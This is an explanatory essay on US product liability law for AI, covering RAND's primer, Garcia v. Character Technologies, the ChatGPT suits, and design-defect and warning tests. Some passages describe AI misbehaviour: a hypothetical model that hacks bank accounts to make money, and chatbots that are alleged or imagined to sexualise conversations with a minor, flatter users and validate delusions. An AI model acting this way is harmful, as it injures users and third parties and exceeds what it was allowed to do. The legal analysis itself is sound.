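# Gregory Smith's RAND analysis of product liability and whether AI systems are products

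## What is the RAND report, and what is product liability?

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a 2024 report on who pays under existing American law if an artificial intelligence (AI) model causes large-scale harm. RAND is an American research organisation that works on public policy. The report deals with tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. One chapter covers product liability, the rules that make commercial sellers and distributors liable for harm caused by defective products. Those rules developed around goods like cars and kitchen appliances, and courts have not settled whether they cover AI models.

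*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates such harm with three invented cases. Researchers at an AI company test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A user tells a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. A company releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims may never have dealt with the developer, and they would want to know whether it owes them anything.

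### The report and its authors

The 65-page report (RR-A3084-1) is subtitled "A Primer for Developers and Policymakers". RAND intends it for those two groups and for other readers without legal training who want to know what liability AI development may bring and how a developer might reduce it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote the report together, including its analysis of products. Ramakrishnan is at Yale Law School. Smith is a policy analyst at RAND with a law degree from Columbia. His biography at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, where he was a visiting fellow, lists work on AI and national security, including a long-running crisis simulation about risks from the most advanced models. Ramakrishnan has since made his own proposals on the same subject in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote alone.

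RAND published another report on nearly the same subject in the same year, and the two are easy to confuse. *Liability for harms from AI systems* (2024), by Smith, Stanley and three others, does not include Ramakrishnan or Downey as authors. Its number, RR-A3243-4, places it in a different RAND project, a set of short papers on what American policymakers might learn from the European Union's AI Act. insideAI News' *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024) describes the first two papers in that set, one on general-purpose models and one on privacy. The chapter "Are AI Systems Products" is in the longer primer, RR-A3084-1.

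After an introduction and an overview of tort law, the primer covers four grounds on which someone might sue an AI developer. The first is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it takes up about twelve pages. Product liability follows with about nine. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, gets three pages, and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, gets two. The last chapter covers two possible obstacles to a suit: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from much liability for what other people post.

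The amount of space the report gives to negligence fits its main conclusions. RAND's published key findings, which the blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces, start from a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. AI developers have this duty by default, even if no legislature passes a law about AI. None of the key findings is specific to products. Product liability is therefore an additional risk, and a developer could still be liable for negligence if a court ruled that its model was not a product.

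### Negligence

Most American tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures also change it. According to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a short Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, a plaintiff (the person who sues) ordinarily has to prove four things to win a negligence case: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

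In the example of the worm that escapes from the laboratory, duty is probably easy to establish. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Breach is harder to prove, because the owners of the damaged machines would have to show that the company's containment measures fell short of reasonable care, and the company would hold most of the evidence about those measures. The owners might be able to point to a precaution that other AI companies take and this one skipped, since courts generally treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence.

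Courts have also been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue, than claims for personal injury or property damage. A firm whose machines the worm destroyed would have a better claim than a firm that lost a week of sales because its supplier's machines were down. This limits negligence claims over AI, because much of the harm a misbehaving model might cause would be purely financial.

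### Why a plaintiff may prefer a product claim

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The Congressional Research Service gives product liability as a prominent example. The plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts have given for the rule is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured consumer.

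Berbari and Laws, two lawyers who write about AI and product liability, use a defective toaster as their example of something that clearly counts as a product. Suppose a toaster's faulty thermostat fails to switch it off, and it sets fire to a kitchen. If the owner sues in negligence, she has to find out what the manufacturer did wrong. It may have failed to check a bad batch of thermostats from a supplier, but the records are in the manufacturer's hands. The manufacturer may also be able to show that it tested a sample from every batch, as a careful company would, and that this unit was not in the sample. If the jury thinks that was reasonable, there was no breach and she loses.

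In a product claim, the same answer does not help the manufacturer. She has to show that the thermostat was faulty when the toaster left the factory and that the fault started the fire. If she does, the manufacturer pays, however good its testing was. She can probably sue the shop as well. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, plaintiffs can generally sue anyone in the chain of commerce, including retailers, even if that defendant did not know about the defect.

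Strict liability relieves her only of proving carelessness. She still has to prove the defect, which may require an expert witness and the damaged thermostat.

### Section 402A and the three kinds of defect

The toaster owner's claim goes back to a Restatement, one of the American Law Institute's summaries of American common law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, from the mid-1960s, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. The section applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user without substantial change, and it does. That condition could matter for AI models, which other companies often modify before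 anybody uses them. The vast majority of states have adopted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a tort law textbook.

Strict liability made it much easier for injured people to recover damages. In response, many states passed statutes from the 1980s onward that limited what plaintiffs could get, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). In 1998 the American Law Institute published a new text on product liability, part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, to supersede section 402A. The text divides defects into three kinds and sets a separate standard for each.

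A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The toaster with the bad thermostat has one, because the manufacturer meant the thermostat to work and in the other units it does. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. If the manufacturer left out an automatic cut-off that would have been cheap and effective, every toaster of that model is defective, including those that have never burnt anything. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning defect is a flaw in what the seller told people about the product. If the casing gets hot enough to light a curtain and the seller doesn't say so on the box or in the manual, the toaster may be defective even though its design is sound and the factory followed it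 exactly.

These standards are not equally strict. The manufacturing defect standard applies no matter how careful the seller was, while the design and warning standards depend on "foreseeable" risks and "reasonable" alternatives, which are terms from negligence law. The short guide from the Congressional Research Service describes product liability simply as a strict liability tort, which is a fair first approximation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it more accurate to call it a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. The wording of the Third Restatement supports their view. The toaster owner's advantage is greatest when her toaster has a manufacturing defect. If her complaint is about the design, she may have to propose a better one, and the manufacturer can dispute what was reasonable. According to the textbook, this apparent requirement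 of an alternative design has been controversial.

The difference between a bad unit and a bad design matters a great deal for AI. The headings of the RAND chapter mention design defects twice and also defective warnings, but not manufacturing defects, probably because a developer can copy a trained model exactly. A copy that behaves dangerously is normally the same as every other copy, so the plaintiff's complaint is about how the developer built the model. This is the kind of product liability claim that most resembles negligence, and how much she gains by bringing it instead of an ordinary negligence claim depends on which test for a design defect the court uses.

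### Differences between states, and juries

The toaster owner's chances also depend on which state she lives in. In a 1976 ruling (available on Justia), the Alabama Supreme Court accepted a complaint that closely followed the wording of section 402A and held that the plaintiff did not have to allege negligence. But the court declined to adopt the Restatement's idea of strict liability as a whole and kept a concept of "fault". A state can therefore use the language of section 402A but mean something different by it.

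Even within one state, and with decades of precedent, the rules can be hard to apply. *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which the CALI textbook reprints, was a dispute about bolts on a truck's axle. In 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford truck in Austin, Texas, and hit two parked cars. The truck's rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma said a manufacturing defect had caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. The jury sided with Ledesma by eleven to one and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the state's standard jury question, which the trial judge had used, was wrong. It asked whether the truck was in an unreasonably dangerous condition, but not whether it departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might therefore have found a design defect without the proof of a safer design that Texas law requires.

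The RAND primer finds "substantial uncertainty" about how courts will apply tort law to AI, mostly for ordinary reasons. Each state has its own tort law, and complicated rules determine which state's law governs a dispute, based partly on where the harm happened. Lay juries then apply broad standards such as "reasonable care" to the facts, and with a new technology they have few earlier verdicts to guide them. If a model did damage in many states, its developer could face many suits under different rules, with different results.

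The report's clearest example is misuse by a third party, such as a criminal who builds a computer worm with someone else's AI model. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling another person to do harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts in practice require the misuse to be especially foreseeable, and some may refuse to impose liability even then. States have already divided this way over guns, and the report suggests they may also divide over AI.

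When the law is uncertain, a plausible suit is expensive and risky to fight, so a developer or its insurer will often have strong reasons to settle, and a settlement leaves no ruling to guide later cases. Liability for a large enough disaster could also bankrupt the developer, leaving some victims unpaid even if the law supported their claims. The authors suggest that legislatures may wish to clarify the rules. Until they do, a plaintiff who brings a product claim against an AI developer faces one more uncertainty than the owner of the toaster, because the court must first decide whether a model is a product.

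## Is an AI model a product or a service?

The products chapter of the RAND primer opens with this question, under the heading "Are AI Systems Products", then covers the tests for defective design and the rules on warnings. Those rules would matter little to developers if AI systems were plainly not products, but the key findings that *AI Liability* reproduces do not include a yes or no answer. Courts had already disagreed about software when RAND published the primer. In the autumn of 2023, two courts in California, one state and one federal, reached opposite conclusions about whether social media platforms are products.

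Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, though some recent decisions had favoured treating it as a product.

### Why the label matters

If a court decides that a model is a service, the injured person normally has to sue for negligence. *Built to Blame*, an article on the divide between products and services, explains that the court would then ask whether the service met a reasonable standard of care, which often comes from a profession such as medicine or law. AI development has no long-established professional standard, so a breach would be even harder to prove than usual.

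Negligence law may not help with some injuries. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that carelessly releases a model which foreseeably talks to a child in a highly sexualised way, causing severe distress but no physical injury. The law of negligence imposes a duty to avoid purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and he thinks this case falls outside them. A product liability claim might have a better chance, because one test for a defect is whether the product is as safe as consumers legitimately expect. Still, he would prefer to widen the duty in negligence.

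*Deditch v. Uber Technologies*, an Ohio case about a ride-sharing app, shows another way a plaintiff could be left without a remedy. The plaintiff sued for negligence. According to Segura and Lanphear, two product liability defence lawyers at Reed Smith, Uber agreed that its app was not a product under Ohio's product liability statute, but argued that the same statute had abolished the negligence claim. In July 2025 the federal court hearing the case referred the issue to the Ohio Supreme Court. If Uber is right, a person harmed by a defective app that is not a product may be unable to bring either a product liability claim or a negligent design claim in Ohio.

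### The case for calling it a service

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used similarly enough to tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when sold commercially.

Some state legislatures have defined "product" more narrowly. Berbari and Laws quote Tennessee's statute, which covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's, which limits products to "tangible personal property". Judges in those states have much less room than judges applying the Restatement to reason by analogy from a toaster to an app. Berbari and Laws say that courts routinely dismissed product liability claims about software because of this distinction between tangible goods and digital systems.

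AI models also look like services because of how people use them. A customer typically types into a website while the model runs on the company's computers. She may pay by the month, and she never takes possession of anything. This argument is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because users can then keep and run their own copies.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, held that a risk-assessment algorithm was not a product. New Jersey courts were using the tool to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for it after a man whom a court had released allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit reasoned that the foundation had not distributed the tool commercially, and that the tool supplied information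 and recommendations, which the court did not think were comparable to tangible property. The decision is not binding precedent. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions could not rely on the first reason but might be able to rely on the second.

That second reason reflects a worry about strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to choose wild mushrooms to eat. Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. A book's paper and binding are a product, but the court would not extend product liability to the ideas in it, because publishers and authors might become too afraid to share information. The court accepted that aeronautical charts are different, since pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might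 be different too. A language model can be like the guidebook when it gives bad advice about mushrooms, or like the chart when it operates a company's accounting software.

### The case for calling it a product

In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim about a dating app. According to Segura and Lanphear, the court concluded that the whole app was a product after looking at how the company designed it, marketed it to the public and made money from it. The court also relied on the purpose of strict liability, which is to place the cost of an injury on whoever is best able to prevent it.

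That reasoning fits a commercial AI model quite well. Millions of people use the same model, as millions might own the same toaster, and they have no practical way to inspect it. The developer chose the training data and ran the safety tests, so it is much better placed than any user to find a dangerous flaw.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan describes as probably the most prominent defender of this view, also argues that adopting it would supplement regulation. In Lawfare, she proposes that regulators monitor AI closely before it reaches the market, as they do with some other dangerous products, and that injured people be able to sue afterwards.

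Ramakrishnan himself is less convinced, although he thinks the product label may be defensible on balance. In a product liability case, the jury focuses on the finished product and what its consumers can expect. With AI, he thinks, the jury may need to look at the developer's procedures and the interests of everyone the model affects. For instance, the victims of a criminal's computer worm could still bring a product claim, but a test based on consumers' expectations does not fit them well. He also notes that product liability requires a sale or some other distribution, so negligence would still matter in many cases even if a court clearly ruled that models are products.

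### Rulings on social media and ride-sharing apps

The 2023 federal decision came in a large group of suits, mostly by parents, alleging that several social media companies had designed their platforms to be addictive and had harmed children. The companies asked the federal trial court for Northern California to dismiss the product liability claims. According to Chambers, they argued that product liability could not apply because platforms are services.

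The court considered the allegedly defective features one at a time, asking whether each resembled something in a tangible product, rather than treating the matter as all or nothing. Parental controls on an app, for example, do much the same job as a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle. Segura and Lanphear report that the court found a tangible counterpart for every function it analysed this way and let those design claims proceed.

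A California state court had reached the opposite result on 13 October 2023, in a parallel set of suits. It held that social media platforms are not products under California law, but it allowed the families' negligence claims to continue. The ruling changed what the families had to prove.

The federal method helps a plaintiff who complains about something like a missing age check, but it is harder to apply to the central behaviour of an AI model. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, no part of a toaster or a medicine bottle is obviously comparable. A court could compare the whole chatbot with a product, as the *Grindr* court did with an app, but it would then have to address the objection about ideas.

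In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that a ride-sharing app is a product under product liability law. This ruling carries more weight than the 2023 decisions and *Grindr*, which all came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges. However, the Missouri Supreme Court could disagree, and a ride-sharing app is much more limited than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on very broad data.

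### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025, the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a chatbot built on a foundation model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with AI-generated characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, she alleged in her complaint that the chatbot had sexual conversations with her son, told him it loved him and did not direct him to help when he confided that he was thinking of suicide.

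Garcia's claims included strict liability for a defective design. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company answered that the chatbot is software and not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Segura and Lanphear give inadequate age verification as an example of a design feature that Garcia could sue over.

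The judge in *Garcia* was deciding a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Lawyers and commentators sometimes cite the case as a holding that chatbots are products, which is a little too strong. Anderson Kill says more carefully that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Character.AI was a product. She had not yet had to prove this, or that the app was defective or had caused her son's death.

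The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, and the court refused in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with four similar ones, Ramakrishnan notes, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but are free to disagree with it, and it doesn't address what a jury should decide at trial.

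### Suits against OpenAI

More rulings could come from the suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them, filed across California. Despite its title, the order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The judge paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until one judge could be assigned to all of them. The lawyers who asked for coordination acknowledged a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

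In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was about whether the federal court should wait for the state cases. There is little in the ruling about whether ChatGPT is a product.

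OpenAI has other defences that do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it asked a federal court to throw out a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what he planned and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

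### Free speech and Section 230

Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas also matters for defences outside product law, including the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to penalise speech. A court order to pay damages can count as a penalty. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a plaintiff has a better chance with a complaint about the age check than with one about the answers. The defendants in *Garcia* raised this defence early, but the judge was not persuaded at that stage. Futurism quotes her reply that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The defendants remained free to try again with more evidence.

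The Section 230 defence depends on the content coming from somebody else. In *Nazario v. ByteDance* (2025), a New York court distinguished between passively delivering such content and using a child's personal data to target him with it. Segura and Lanphear report that the court let the product and negligence claims continue because the targeting could be a design defect if the plaintiff proved it. To use Section 230, a chatbot company would also have to persuade a court that the answers its own model composes are somebody else's content.

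The boundary between design and content is much less clear for a chatbot than for a social network. The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases complain of "heightened sycophancy", meaning that the model flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They describe this as a design choice, and it is one in that training shapes how a model responds. But users encounter the sycophancy only in the model's words. OpenAI can therefore argue that the complaint is about content, while the plaintiffs can argue that it is about the process that produced the content. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court that follows *Garcia* will need some further reason to prefer one.

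### Attempts to settle the question

Congress could settle the question nationwide by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal product liability claims against developers. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists the bill as a proposal. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

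Other federal proposals take different approaches. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

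A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 would put a duty of care, a concept from negligence law, on AI companies. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That could matter a great deal to anyone hoping the states will act first.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026) that the rules for cars and power tools should also apply to the most powerful AI systems. Tsalidis's accompanying model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is written for state legislatures to adopt and has no legal force until one does.

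Section 4 of the model bill would make a frontier AI model a product for all purposes of the state's product liability law. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model is intangible, that it learns, that customers use it as a service, or that it acted autonomously. Ramakrishnan notes that California has already passed a law against the autonomy defence. Section 5 would make the developer the manufacturer unless it proved that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as a substantial alteration.

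The model bill would also treat harmful outputs "as the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. The phrase could mean that each output is a product, or only that the law should attribute the output to the model. On either reading, the bill would extend product liability to the content of a model's outputs, which the judge in *Garcia* did not do. A developer would probably challenge that part under the First Amendment, and a state cannot remove that defence by changing its definition of a product.

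Judges may also get guidance from the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles, based on existing tort law, for deciding who is responsible for harm from AI. The Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024, and the participants include Ramakrishnan and James Anderson of RAND. Courts would not have to follow the principles, and a judge in Ohio or Tennessee would still have to apply that state's statute.

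The European Union has answered the question in a 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and AI systems (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025), even when a company supplies the software as a service. The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026 and does not bind American courts.

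## When would an AI model count as defective?

If a court decides that a chatbot is a product, the injured person still has to show that it was defective. An injury alone does not prove a defect, since people can cut themselves on well-made knives. A chatbot can also pass one test for defects and fail another. The RAND chapter covers the risk-utility test for designs, then the consumer expectations test together with the malfunction doctrine, and then warnings.

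### The risk-utility test

A design fails the risk-utility test if its risks outweigh its benefits. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains how courts came to use it. When section 402A appeared, most cases were about manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that made a Coca-Cola bottle explode. Plaintiffs later began to challenge designs, for which strict liability was harder to justify, so courts asked juries to weigh a design's good features against its bad ones. Most courts now use some version of this test for design claims, although Clune (2024) calls the standard for design defects one of the most controversial issues in product liability.

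California's version of the risk-benefit test is in standard jury instruction 1204, which Ramakrishnan reproduces. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. If she does, she wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the severity and likelihood of the potential harm, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. The judge can add other relevant factors.

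The Third Restatement is harder on plaintiffs because it requires them to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey calls this requirement especially demanding and says courts have not widely adopted it. In California, the feasibility of a safer design is only one factor, and the company bears the burden of proof on the overall balance.

The burden of proof probably matters more for an AI model than for a toaster. An expert can buy a toaster, take it apart and build a safer one. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot might propose a filter that detects talk of suicide, or a rule that ends certain conversations, but the company has the model, the conversation logs and the results of its own safety tests.

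In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously injures five of them in one year. At $4 million per injury, the expected harm is $20 million. The company could have added a safeguard that prevents 60% of this harm, or $12 million. The safeguard would cost $6 million to build and run. It would also interrupt some harmless conversations, making the chatbot less useful to other customers, a loss of $5 million. The total cost of $11 million is less than the $12 million of harm prevented, so the chatbot fails the test without the safeguard. If the lost usefulness were $8 million, the total would be $14 million and the chatbot would pass.

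Lost usefulness is the hardest of these figures to measure, and the outcome of the case depends on it. The company's economist will put it at $8 million and the plaintiff's at $5 million, and the jury may not know whom to believe. If so, the company should lose in California, where it must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, but the plaintiff should lose in a state that puts the burden on her.

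The California instruction could also confuse jurors about which benefits count. If each user gets $20 of value from the chatbot in a year, its total benefit is $200 million, ten times the harm. A juror who compared those two totals would approve almost any popular chatbot. The factors about alternative designs suggest a narrower comparison, between what the company and its users gained from leaving out the safeguard and the injuries the safeguard would have prevented.

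### Is bad testing a bad design?

This calculation assumes that the plaintiff can name a safeguard, but her real complaint may be that the company did not test the model enough. Ramakrishnan points out that the weights are "discovered rather than designed", because an automated process of trial and error finds them during pre-training, the central stage of building a foundation model.

Developers design some parts of a chatbot in the ordinary sense, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. If the prompt puts great weight on pleasing the user, a plaintiff can blame it for the model's flattery. But even with a faultless prompt, the model might have a hidden tendency to encourage delusions, which better testing would have revealed. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking a jury about the cost of "an alternative design" would then be confusing, or at best an indirect way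 of asking how much testing the company should have done. Under California's negligence instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, which addresses testing much more directly.

Sharkey had already defended the product approach in a 2024 law review article, which Ramakrishnan quotes. She argued that a plaintiff could base a product claim on a developer's choices about training settings, data cleaning and testing. Ramakrishnan accepts this but objects that a jury thinking about a finished product may give those choices the wrong weight. Sharkey can reply that testing has long been part of product law. She cites a court's statement that a manufacturer must test its product adequately to learn whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

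Sharkey's answer seems good enough for the hypothetical chatbot, because the plaintiff can propose the same chatbot with the safeguard added. The plaintiff can then use the poor testing to explain why the company released the chatbot without it.

Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger when no better model was available. If nobody knew how to train out the dangerous tendency, a careful company might have delayed the release, but a delay is not an alternative design. Under the Third Restatement, a product can be defective without a safer alternative only if it has very little social value, and a popular general-purpose chatbot has a good deal. The objection also works when the fault lies with people. If employees who monitor a model for dangerous use miss the warning signs, it is hard to say that the model itself should have been different.

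Many states let a plaintiff bring a negligence claim alongside the design defect claim, which Ramakrishnan concedes reduces the problem. Some of the problem remains because the jury hears both claims together and courts often insist on consistent answers. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors could not find a Chevrolet Blazer's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A plaintiff who loses the design defect claim may therefore lose her negligent design claim too.

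### The consumer expectations test

Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune notes that the test originally applied to every kind of defect under section 402A. The plaintiff must prove that the product fell short of those expectations and that this caused her injury. She does not have to propose a better design, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that a safer one would have cost too much.

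The result for the invented chatbot depends on how it injured people. One of the five might have told the chatbot that his neighbours were poisoning him, and it might have agreed and praised his insight, after which he stopped eating and became seriously ill. Jurors could read that conversation and decide that no ordinary user would expect such a response. The company could then lose even if the lost usefulness was $8 million and the chatbot passed the risk-utility test.

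Another of the five might have taken the wrong dose of a medicine because the chatbot misread a table. Her injury could be just as bad, but her claim is weaker, because many people know that chatbots make mistakes and the company may have said so on the screen.

A company's marketing can also raise consumers' expectations. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. The states also object to claims that the product is generally "trustworthy and reliable". If OpenAI did tell parents that ChatGPT was safe, an injured family could use those statements as evidence of what consumers expected.

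Plaintiffs take a risk if they rely on the consumer expectations test alone. In California they can use it only where ordinary consumers know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, a limit the state's supreme court set in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a mother had left her key fob in a Tesla she had bought four days earlier. Her two-year-old son climbed in and started the car, which hit her. She relied solely on consumer expectations. After she had presented her evidence, the trial judge ruled for Tesla without sending the case to the jury, and the California Court of Appeal affirmed. Consumers are much more familiar with cars than with chatbots, so plaintiffs' lawyers in AI cases have good reason to argue risk-utility as well.

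The test also works badly for people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan describes a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by the victim of a criminal who had made the fertiliser into a weapon. She could not show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. If the man in the example had attacked a neighbour instead of making himself ill, the neighbour could face the same argument. The risk-utility test is better for the neighbour because it lets a court count her injury along with everyone else's, although Ramakrishnan warns that courts sometimes let consumers' expectations influence that test too.

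### The malfunction doctrine

The malfunction doctrine helps a plaintiff who cannot identify the specific flaw. If a new toaster explodes, the remains may not reveal which part failed. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may still infer a defect if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes, such as misuse, do not fully explain what happened. Negligence law has a similar rule for accidents that normally happen only when someone has been careless.

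This would help the man with the delusion. Even if nobody can trace the chatbot's reply to particular weights, he can show the jury the conversation. The company would look for another explanation, for example that he had deliberately tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. The woman who took the wrong dose would have more trouble, because a chatbot making a factual error is less unusual than a toaster exploding, and so is weaker evidence that something was wrong with this particular product.

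The doctrine is also hard to apply to AI because the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This is reasonably clear for an airbag. The manufacturer decides what should make the bag inflate, and if it inflates as specified but a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers usually express AI safety measures as goals, such as filtering out harmful content, so every harmful answer that gets past the filter departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is.

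If the company in the example installs its safeguard, three of the five injuries no longer happen, but it could be strictly liable for the other two because it had tried to prevent them. A company that never had that goal would not be liable for departing from it, so such a rule would penalise developers for adding safeguards.

Courts could avoid this result by returning to an older reading of section 402A, under which a product malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. People who have received an adequate warning about a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be perfectly safe, so the two remaining injuries would not automatically count as malfunctions. This solution is attractive, but it depends heavily on the warning. A company could try to lower expectations by warning users about everything, and courts would have to decide which failures a warning can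 excuse.

Ramakrishnan would instead add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a model did something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. He is also open to strict product liability for a narrow class of especially alarming behaviour, such as actively validating a user's clearly psychotic delusions, as the invented chatbot did.

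### Failure to warn

A seller has to give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks that are not obvious. A plaintiff generally has to show that the seller knew or should have known about the risk, that its warning was inadequate, and that an adequate one would have prevented the injury.

If the company's own tests showed that the invented chatbot sometimes reinforces delusions, the risk was plainly foreseeable. If the company never ran the tests, the plaintiff can argue that it should have known. The duty to warn can also continue after the sale. Sharkey cites section 10 of the Third Restatement, which supports such a duty when a seller later learns, or reasonably should learn, of a substantial risk. A chatbot company can show every user a notice at their next login, whereas a toaster manufacturer may struggle to find its old customers. If the chatbot company learned of the first injury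 in January and said nothing, a person injured in December would have a strong argument that it failed to warn.

Developers may need to warn people other than users. Parents may need to know about risks to their children, and businesses may need to know about risks in a model they are building into their own products. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn workers who were exposed to asbestos from another company's parts, which were fitted after the turbines were sold. Drawing on this case, Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might have to warn people, or build in safeguards, once it learns that others are retraining the model to make sexual images of children. However, state courts do not have to follow *DeVries* because it was a maritime case.

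A warning does not necessarily make up for an unsafe design. Under the commentary to the Third Restatement, a seller should normally adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning, because some users will not notice the warning or act on it. A notice that the chatbot may reinforce false beliefs would do little to help a man convinced that his beliefs are true, and his neighbour would never see it.

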